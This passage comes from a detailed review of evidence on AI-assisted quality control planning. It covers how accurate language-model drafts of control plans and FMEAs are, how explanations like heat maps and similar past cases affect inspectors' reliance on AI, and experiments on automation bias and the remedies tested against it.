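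The saving leaves out the review, which engineers have to do either way. With 43 minutes of review included in both cases, the total falls from between 128 and 171 minutes to 48, a saving of 63% to 72%. Review would then take up about nine-tenths of the remaining time, and an engineer who rushed the review could save more time but let errors through.

Even a low error rate adds up in a long document. Suppose a control plan has 30 lines, each with four values (tolerance, sample size, frequency and gauge). If a model got 2.9% of the values wrong, as with the alarms, the plan would contain three or four errors on average. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of such plans would have none. The specifications in the ABB test were also fairly tidy, because a language model wrote them from textbooks and plant diagrams and engineers then checked them. Real specifications may be incomplete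 or inconsistent.

Some parts of a document are easier to draft than others. *A Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* tested whether a program could identify how pieces of car software depend on each other. The program found all 95 documented dependencies in 15 modules without adding any false ones, and three safety engineers considered its analyses useful as first drafts. Finding the dependencies required no judgement because they were already in the documents.

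Language models are less accurate when a task calls for judgement. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, had language models draft FMEAs from diagrams of car systems and compared the results with expert-validated answers. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, but only 70% to 90% accurate at rating severity, occurrence and detection. They also couldn't reliably propose new detection measures, which is a serious weakness for control planning, where the main task is choosing how to detect a fault.

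Models may be more useful for suggesting what could go wrong. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* asked product safety professionals to judge ChatGPT's work. ChatGPT did better at brainstorming possible failures and remedies, but the professionals found some of its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. For a new crimp, a planner could reasonably ask a model for twenty ways it might fail, look up the current tolerances and past results, and then choose the inspection without a draft from the model.

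### Why a draft is harder to check than a case

When a program retrieves a past case, the planner can open it and compare it with the current situation. A draft written by a language model may combine several cases with general knowledge from its training. In work on car crash safety, for example, *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (2025) used a prompt that told a model to integrate similar data from multiple reports and give more weight to recurring problems. Combining cases can produce a good overview, but it can also leave out the conditions that made a measure work.

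Suppose a draft control plan for crimps on aluminium wire calls for measuring five in every thousand. The frequency comes from a plan for copper wire, where a force sensor also monitored every press stroke. The gauge specified in the draft comes from an aluminium plan, and the sensor is left out. Every line matches a real plan, but no plant has used the combination. A planner who opened the copper case would have seen the wire material and the sensor next to the sampling frequency.

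Such problems can be hard to notice in a well-written document. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents written by language models with ones written by human experts. The two could closely resemble each other, as measured by a text-similarity program. But when the researchers compared the best set by hand, they found that the models had defined requirements too early, given estimates without support and specified too much detail. In a control plan, an unsupported estimate might be a sample size of five that nobody calculated.

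One remedy is to show the source of each line. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) tested a program that writes inspection reports with maintenance recommendations. For each defect, the program retrieves one of 42 written procedures, and an expert scored what share of the recommendations came directly from the retrieved text. This check catches invented recommendations but not those that follow the wrong procedure, so a reviewer also has to check that the procedure fits the defect.

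D'Souza and colleagues limit the information they give the model. For one assembly step, their program provides the part name (M4 hex bolt), the quantity (four), the material and the tightening torque (2.5 newton metres), and instructs the model to write one sentence and add no other facts. An ordinary sorting algorithm puts the steps in order. The model may still fail to follow these instructions, but a reviewer can check each sentence against a short record in seconds. The researchers suggest the same approach for inspection plans.

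Their program then flags possible problems, partly with simple rules about part names, and won't export the manual until a person has resolved every required flag. The only test used a built-in six-part assembly and involved no independent expert. One rule put an electrical warning on the step for the motor bracket because the part's name contains "motor". A bracket isn't an electrical component, but the warning still appeared in the exported manual.

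The warning was harmless, and whoever cleared the flags may have left it in deliberately. But the example shows that someone can clear a flag to unlock an export without correcting the text. A control planning program could require more than a click, such as having the planner open the source of each sampling frequency and confirm that the material, press and other controls are the same. This would be tedious for 30 lines, so the requirement might apply only to critical features and to lines that combine several sources.

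The program also doesn't keep reviewers' edits. At Electric Boat, the engineer who changed "repair" to "replace" improved the library for the next person. D'Souza and colleagues are cautious about storing edits because they could also spread a reviewer's mistake. A plant could keep each edit with its author and reason, and wait for the results of the new plan before letting the program recommend it to others.

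## How explanations change inspectors' reliance on AI

When a planner opens the past plan behind a recommended sampling frequency, that plan explains the recommendation, and the planner can judge whether the reasoning holds. Explanations should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but in some experiments they have had the opposite effect. In the experiments closest to factory quality work, inspectors judged single items and did not plan inspections, so applying the results to control plans takes some inference.

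### Heat maps at a Siemens factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker looked at pictures of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approved or rejected each one. An AI model gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect, such as a missing component, and that the model could be wrong. Some randomly chosen workers also saw a heat map highlighting the areas where a defect seemed likely.

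Fifty-six workers took part. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board, which left 48 workers and 9,600 judgements.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

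Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that the worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. A worker who approved every board would judge 86% of them correctly but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Workers who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI alone, so Siemens would have caught more defects on these boards by following the score. Of the workers who also saw heat maps, 73% did better than the AI.

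The paper also reports that the median error rate fell five-fold when workers had heat maps rather than only a score. The average error rate fell only about three-fold, from 11.4% to 3.7%, probably because a few workers still did badly with heat maps. No group worked without AI, so we don't know how much either kind of help improved on unaided inspection.

The accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, passing two defective ones and flagging three good ones. Workers who saw only the score corrected 4.3 of these mistakes on average, and workers with heat maps corrected 4.8. The difference was much larger on the other 195 boards, where workers who saw only the score wrongly overruled the AI about 13 times and workers with heat maps about 3 times. Most of the heat maps' benefit therefore came from workers accepting correct advice, and the evidence on how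 they handle wrong advice comes from only five boards.

A worker who sees only a low score knows that something may be wrong with a board but not where. The workers had about ten seconds per board, and someone who couldn't find the defect might well approve the board. A heat map shows where to look. According to Senoner and colleagues, workers with and without heat maps also had a picture of a faultless board, so those with heat maps could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on a good one. This comparison takes little expertise, which may be why people recruited online gained nearly as much from heat maps as the factory workers did (6.3 percentage points of balanced accuracy, against 7.7). Heat maps didn't slow the factory workers, who took about five seconds per board with or without them.

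Defects were more common in the study than in the workers' normal job. The researchers expect this had little effect on the comparison because both groups saw the same boards. But if only one board in a thousand were defective, workers might pay less attention to the heat maps, and the benefit could be smaller.

In a repeat of the experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but this time they increased agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Radiologists followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions with heat maps, compared with 72.4% without them, and overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7%. A lesion is probably harder to confirm than a missing component, since a radiologist has no picture of the same lung without the lesion.

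### When the highlight is in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) varied whether a simulated AI's explanations were right, which the Siemens experiment didn't do with its heat maps. In each of two experiments, 30 people had five seconds per picture to decide whether one of the 81 bars in a chocolate mould was faulty. Before each picture, they read whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of the trials with AI, they also saw a red box around the supposed fault.

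The AI's verdict and any box were both correct in 70% of the pictures. The other 30% consisted of three equally common errors: the AI missed a fault, it raised a false alarm, or it rightly gave a warning but the box surrounded an intact bar while the fault was elsewhere. The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest faults to see. The table gives the share of wrong decisions:

| | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, verdict and box | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, verdict and box |
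|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right warning, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Right warning, box elsewhere | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed fault | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Intact chocolate, no warning | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Across all pictures, the boxes reduced the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second.

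The participants who went wrong over a misplaced box seem to have looked at the box, seen an intact bar and concluded that the warning was false. They weren't trusting the AI blindly, because anyone who obeyed its verdict would have been right every time. Eye tracking in the second experiment supports this explanation. When the box was in the wrong place, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and they looked at the actual fault in 54% of trials rather than 75%.

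The same shortcut worked well for false alarms, where the boxes helped participants decide a second sooner without making more mistakes. But an empty box can mean either a false alarm or a fault somewhere else, and in these experiments the two were equally common.

Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known that a right verdict can come with a wrong explanation, or may have found it too much effort to search the other bars. They compare the task with one in which a program recognizes a dog in a photograph but highlights the grass. Most people would still believe the picture shows a dog, because they can see it. A small fracture among 81 bars is much easier to miss.

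A planner could make a similar mistake. Suppose a program recommends measuring every crimp and gives a worn tool as the reason, based on a past case. The planner checks the tool, finds that it is new, and rejects the recommendation, keeping the existing sampling plan. If a new supplier's terminals are splitting, the recommendation was still right even though the reason was wrong.

Boxes can be worthwhile even if many are misplaced. In the second experiment, a correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds and a misplaced one caused about 25. Boxes would therefore reduce errors on faulty moulds that the AI flags if more than about 45% of those boxes were in the right place. This assumes that people react the same way however reliable the boxes are. They may not, because earlier research on visual cues found that people rely more on reliable cues and so do worse when a cue is wrong.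 The participants were also mostly students, and two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most factories.

People also look less at the product when AI helps inspect it on real assembly lines. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot arm with a camera that inspects kitchen appliance panels at a Silverline factory. It reports that the time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds and that operators looked at the component 82% less often. The paper treats this as a lighter visual workload, which is a benefit if the camera finds the faults, but it also gives operators fewer chances to notice a fault that the camera misses. Several operators said they felt less engaged and were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI.

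### Similar past cases as explanations

A case-based program can show the past case behind its recommendation, as the 2020 system does. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations that show similar cases with explanations that show feature weights, meaning how much each detail contributed to the AI's answer. Some of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. The others guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

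Participants answered 16 questions alone and then again with the AI's prediction. For half the questions they saw feature weights, and for the other half they saw the two most similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right 62.5% of the time.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI with feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
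| AI with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When participants saw similar cases, they did better than either they or the AI did alone. They couldn't have done this just by copying the nearest case's true answer, which would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time on the wider data.

The AI's record on the similar cases seems to have made the difference. Chen and colleagues give counts for each situation, and adding them up over both tasks shows how often participants reached the right answer when the AI's prediction was wrong:

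| AI's predictions for the two similar cases | Participant was right |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

Two wrong predictions on similar people were a strong and reliable warning. In this experiment, they never appeared with a correct prediction for the new case. Participants could see these errors without knowing how the model worked. The true answers to those two cases also hinted at the right answer to the new one.

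Participants sometimes learned from similar cases what to look for. One participant first thought a person was a psychologist, then switched to teacher after noticing that a similar biography mentioned the same organization. A planner might likewise see a terminal supplier's name in an old case and remember to check who made the current batch.

Similar cases corrected participants' mistakes less often than feature weights did. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, 67% of their final answers on income were right with similar cases, compared with 71% with feature weights. For professions, the figures were 58% and 72%.

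This was a small, exploratory study. Most participants knew a good deal about machine learning, and they had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than a planner with thirty features to get through. Eleven participants preferred feature weights, but seven of them did better with similar cases, which ten others preferred. A plant that chose a display by asking planners which they liked could easily pick the worse one.

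### How a past case can mislead

When the AI had been right about both similar cases but was wrong about the new one, participants gave the wrong answer 24 times out of 33, falsely reassured by its good record on cases that seemed similar.

The 2020 system would constantly give this kind of reassurance because its library leaves out failures. An earlier study by Wang and Yin likewise used only examples that the model had predicted correctly, and it found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature weights. Chen and colleagues think the missing warnings may explain why their own result was different, although the two studies also differed in how they chose examples.

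A program may also measure similarity differently from the planner. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) argues that this undermines case-based decision support. Suppose the four quality numbers for a crimp on a wire with 7 strands closely match those of an old case with 50 strands. One cut strand removes 14% of the thinner wire but only 2% of the thicker one, so a plan that tolerates an occasional cut strand on the old wire could be dangerous on the new one. The four numbers alone would look like a nearly perfect match to the planner, but displaying the strand counts as well would give the planner an obvious reason to reject the recommendation.

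The choice of cases can also push people towards a decision. The same paper warns that a program could do this deliberately by showing distant examples, and treats the nearest case for each possible answer as more neutral evidence. For a crimp, the planner could see the most similar case that used sampling and the most similar one that used full measurement, and would then have to decide which was the better precedent. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites older research that supports showing cases near the boundary between two answers, which are often more informative than the nearest case.

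*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond et al., 2025) suggests something similar for industrial quality control. When the AI is unsure, it would show the inspector similar items that both it and human inspectors had labelled, and where those labels differed. The researchers developed the idea with companies in the car, aerospace and coatings industries but haven't tested it. A control planning library could likewise store the program's recommendation next to the planner's choice.

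Another approach is to show how the differences between two cases should change the answer. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows this from estate agents, who start with the price of a similar house and adjust it. Suppose a house sold for $500,000, and the house being priced has 500 more square feet but is 3 miles farther from the centre. At $20,000 per thousand square feet and $5,000 per mile, the adjustments are +$10,000 and −$15,000, so the estimate is $495,000. The paper gives $505,000 because of a sign error. A reader can catch the error because every step is visible, whereas $505,000 on its own would have looked reasonable.

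Fixed rates like these can be wrong when the houses are very different, so Zhang and colleagues change one feature at a time and follow the AI model's predictions at each step. In their user studies, people made more accurate estimates with this method than with unadjusted cases or simpler adjustments. A control planning program could use the same method to show how the expected number of escaped crimps changes with the wire, then the tool, then the supplier, but it would first need a model that predicts escaped crimps. Showing the steps also helps only if the planner can judge them, because they reproduce any mistakes in the model.

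### What the person can check

Explanations may help mainly when they let people check the answer against something they can see or already know, which would explain these results. A Siemens worker could usually tell whether a board was faulty by comparing the highlighted spot with a good board. In the chocolate experiments, checking an empty box showed that the explanation was wrong, but the fault could still be in any of the other bars.

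Feature weights often gave people even less to check. Chen's participants could dispute a weight only if they knew how much someone's occupation, for example, should count towards a prediction of their income. On eight income questions, participants who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing the weights. In five of these, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI.

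More explanation can make people's decisions worse when the model is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people who labelled items alone with people who had various kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, people who saw its judgement with evidence and reasoning had odds of choosing the right label that were less than half those of unassisted people. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant when people saw the judgement alone, or evidence without a judgement. However, the estimates were still negative, so the study doesn't show that those forms of help are harmless.

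Evidence and explanations may also attract different people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on it less. The link with explanations was weak (a correlation of 0.26), and it may mean only that people who already trusted the AI were happy to read its explanations. But some participants said they checked whether the AI's decision contradicted the evidence and trusted the AI less if it did.

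Choosing a control scenario is more like searching the chocolate mould than checking a circuit board. A planner can compare the number of strands in two wires within seconds, but nothing on the screen directly shows whether checking five crimps in every thousand is enough. The most useful explanation would therefore include how many bad crimps reached the customer under the past plan.

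## Experiments on automation bias

A record of escaped defects can help a planner only if the planner looks at it, and experiments on automation bias test whether people look. Researchers typically give participants some wrong advice and a way to check it, then count how often participants follow the wrong advice. The participants in the experiments below were students, pilots, doctors and people recruited online, not control planners, and most had only seconds or minutes for each decision.

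### Missed events and false prompts in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who used a simple flight simulator with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, has the detailed results. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, the aid announced these events and named the button to press.

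The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events in the session, giving no instruction for six and a false one for the other six. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
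| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the false instructions (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The 1999 paper's abstract emphasizes that students without the aid did better, but that was true only when the aid was wrong. Over the whole session the aid helped, adding about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and losing about 6 on the events it got wrong. Whether it was worth using depends on which events matter most, since missing an engine fire could be worse than missing many map markers.

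The 3% figure also overstates how vigilant the unaided students were. They got 18% of the 88 ordinary events wrong, also without prompts. The error rates probably differ because the researchers counted any button press as noticing one of the six special events, but required the right button for the others. They scored both groups the same way, so comparing 41% with 3% is still fair.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Asking planners whether they check recommendations may therefore be a poor way to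 find out whether they do.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

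Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Over all 40 images, this works out at an accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 70% for the very experienced. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so even the very experienced readers would have done as well by accepting every one. They rejected some of the wrong suggestions, but also about a fifth of the correct ones.

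The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so the radiologists might have made some of the errors anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids this problem by having nine readers each examine 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI had flagged a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for the most experienced it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study doesn't prove that experts are unaffected.

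AI can also make people miss things. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists with AI support detected 7% fewer cancers, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28%. They took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. Cancers were much more common in the study than in normal screening, so the net effect in a clinic is hard to predict.

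### Checking an AI's figures in company reports

A planner who reviews a drafted control plan has to compare each value with a source and know the rules that apply to that value. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 2,784 US residents recruited online. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the final version of the paper in April 2026.

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it that an AI had supposedly extracted from the table, such as a company's 2020 emissions from business travel and other indirect sources. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors and scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

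The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI would last. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the basic £1.95.

Participants who had just seen three wrong figures were about as likely to accept the next wrong one as those who had seen three correct ones. Perhaps they judged each table on its own, or perhaps three tables weren't enough to change what they already thought of AI. A planner who has used a program for a year might well have a stronger impression of it.

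The bonus made no difference either. It was small and most people had little chance of winning it, but some of the errors were also too hard for the participants. They caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as ones with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. These percentages come from very few tables, but the pattern is plausible. A planner would probably notice a sample size of 50 instead of 5 more easily than a sampling plan that doesn't suit aluminium wire.

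Requiring corrections had a more mixed effect than the paper's summary suggests. The extra work made participants more reluctant to reject any figure, so those who had to enter the right figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

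For a control plan, these two effects don't cancel out, because accepting a bad plan can cost far more than rejecting a good one. Rejecting a recommendation can also take much more work than it did in Beck's experiment. Participants there only had to type a number, whereas a planner using the 2020 system has to rank the scenarios by hand. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the correction to someone else. A planner could likewise reject a recommendation and keep the current plan until a colleague has worked out a new one.

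Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures.

The high error rate in Beck's experiment favoured sceptics, so the results don't show that a plant should choose them to review recommendations. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so anyone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly rejects 18%. With Beck's mix of right and wrong figures, the sceptic would score 75% and the enthusiast 72%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the sceptic would still score 75%, but the enthusiast would score 81%. The sceptic would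 still catch more errors, which may matter more for an airbag crimp than for a cup holder.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment shows how conditions change people's responses to an AI, but not whether the AI made people better or worse at reading the tables.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They describe the traditional explanations for automation bias, which are that people trust machines too much or have too little attention left to check them. They also discuss the wish to save mental effort, the difficulty of checking, and differences in expertise and knowledge of AI.

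Excess trust can't fully explain why the students followed false instructions. In the flight simulator, the aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated about 82% on average. They underrated the aid and still followed most of its false instructions. Trust did matter, though, since students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions tended to follow fewer of them.

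Three other studies in Skitka's report suggest that people rely on automation to save effort. Students read about situations in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and learned how reliable each was. They showed no general preference for the computer, and in an aircraft scenario they chose the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checked and dismissed them. Reading a scenario is very different from monitoring a busy screen, but the result is a good reason to show contrary evidence next to a recommendation instead of behind a click.

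The same studies found a preference for action. In a scenario about a nuclear plant, students tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when a mistake could release radioactivity. A planner might similarly accept weak advice to add an inspection more readily than good advice to remove one.

If the simulator students were saving effort, however, they didn't use it elsewhere. Those with the aid kept the symbol on the target no better than those without it, and they reported working just as hard. The aid may have relieved them of responsibility more than of work. Students who said it let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges tended to follow more of its false instructions (a correlation of 0.66), although some may have said so afterwards to excuse their mistakes.

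A different view is that following a system that is usually right can be reasonable, even if it sometimes leads to errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of knee scans in which AI raised clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers blamed automation bias for almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than 2 per 100 scans. The AI prevented about 9 errors per 100 scans, so clinicians who never deferred to it would have done worse.

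This defence is weaker for the flight simulator, where participants could have found the answer by glancing at a gauge. How far deference is reasonable depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. A planner can compare the wire material in two cases within seconds, so not doing so is hard to excuse. Measuring every crimp in a batch of 2,000 takes much longer, and skipping it may be sensible if the part is a cheap bracket.

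The way researchers count errors can also exaggerate the bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but some residents might have given that answer without the AI. Only a comparison with unaided decisions, as in the flight simulator and the aneurysm study, can separate errors caused by the AI from errors people would have made anyway.

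### Remedies that researchers have tested

People who decide before seeing the advice have their own opinion to defend, but they may still give it up too easily. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms without AI and then again with it. When they changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing attention to something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

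A changed rating can therefore mean that the rater looked at the image again or simply deferred. A planning program could distinguish the two by asking planners who change their minds what new fact persuaded them. "The old case had the same terminal supplier" is a good answer, whereas "the program is usually right" shows that the planner hasn't checked this case.

A forced delay makes people wait before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, cited in Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues' *Check the box!*, 2023) found that delays and other features designed to make people think can reduce overreliance. Their participants liked the most effective designs least, so planners might work around a delay. Extra time also may not be enough, because people in Beck's experiment who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

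Kupfer and colleagues tested warnings and accountability. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters who had to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, but for each job it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it didn't recognize. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages. The researchers didn't test a checklist, although the paper's title suggests one.

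One group read a warning that similar systems make errors. For the first job, its members opened about 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the control group. But they didn't choose significantly better applicants:

| | Control group | Warned of errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best applicants chosen for the first job, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
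| Best applicants chosen for the second job, out of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

All three groups scored so close to the maximum that the task left little room for improvement. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, so checking may still be worthwhile. However, the warned group rated its decisions more highly than the control group did, without being measurably more accurate. A warning could likewise make planners think better of their decisions without improving them.

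The other group learned that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. They checked no more than the control group. In earlier flight simulations, responsibility for accuracy had reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment may already expect someone to judge them, which would hide the effect. They also cite research in which accountability helped when people had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. If that is right, asking a planner to list the checks behind a decision should work better than asking for a signature.

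Skitka's report describes a second simulator experiment, which directly tested the effect of training on 144 students. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of the six false instructions, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed more than 40% of the false instructions.

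Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second person reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.9 out of 6. The experimenters had told both people to monitor the screen, but the second person also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a colleague who approves a control plan usually has other work. A plant shouldn't assume that a second signature will catch what the first planner missed.

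Medical research also gives little reason to expect warnings or general training to prevent automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had received AI training.

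Experiencing a system's errors may reduce automation bias more than hearing about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of process control in which people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less later. They suggest programming occasional errors into a system and pointing them out when the user overlooks them. This would be dangerous in a live control plan, but a plant could do it safely in an exercise.

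### Do people and AI do better together?

Programs often display a confidence level with each recommendation to help people decide whether to follow it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found no significant benefit from displaying confidence levels or explanations.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 with experiments on generative AI, such as language models. The two analyses draw on almost entirely different studies but have similar results:

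| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In the flight simulator, students were right on 84 events alone and 89 with the aid, while the aid alone was right on 88. The aid improved the students' results, but the combination was barely better than the aid alone.

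The 2024 analysis found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments showed both patterns using the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

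Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, experienced planners would gain the most from a recommendation, while beginners might do better to follow it unless a rule told them otherwise. But plants are most likely to buy such a program to help beginners.

The type of task also mattered. In making decisions, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). In creating content, they seemed to do better than either alone, although that gain (g = +0.19) could be due to chance. Choosing a control scenario is a decision, while listing the ways a crimp might fail is closer to creating content.

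In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in 2024. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because the experiments with these features may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

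Dividing the work still makes sense for control planning. A program can calculate how likely a sample is to miss a fault and find every past case with the same terminal, and it will do both faster than a planner. The planner can find out whether the supplier has changed or the press has started making an odd noise. This way, nobody has to judge a finished recommendation in a single step.

A plant also can't apply the main result directly, because it rarely knows whether its planners or its program would choose better inspections alone.

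### Slower decisions and later feedback

Planners have more time than most of the people in these experiments. A planner with half an hour for one crimp can open the old case, call the supplier and look at the press. This should reduce errors caused by divided attention, though not those caused by failing to understand a rule. The advantage shrinks if the planner has to approve thirty lines before the end of a shift.

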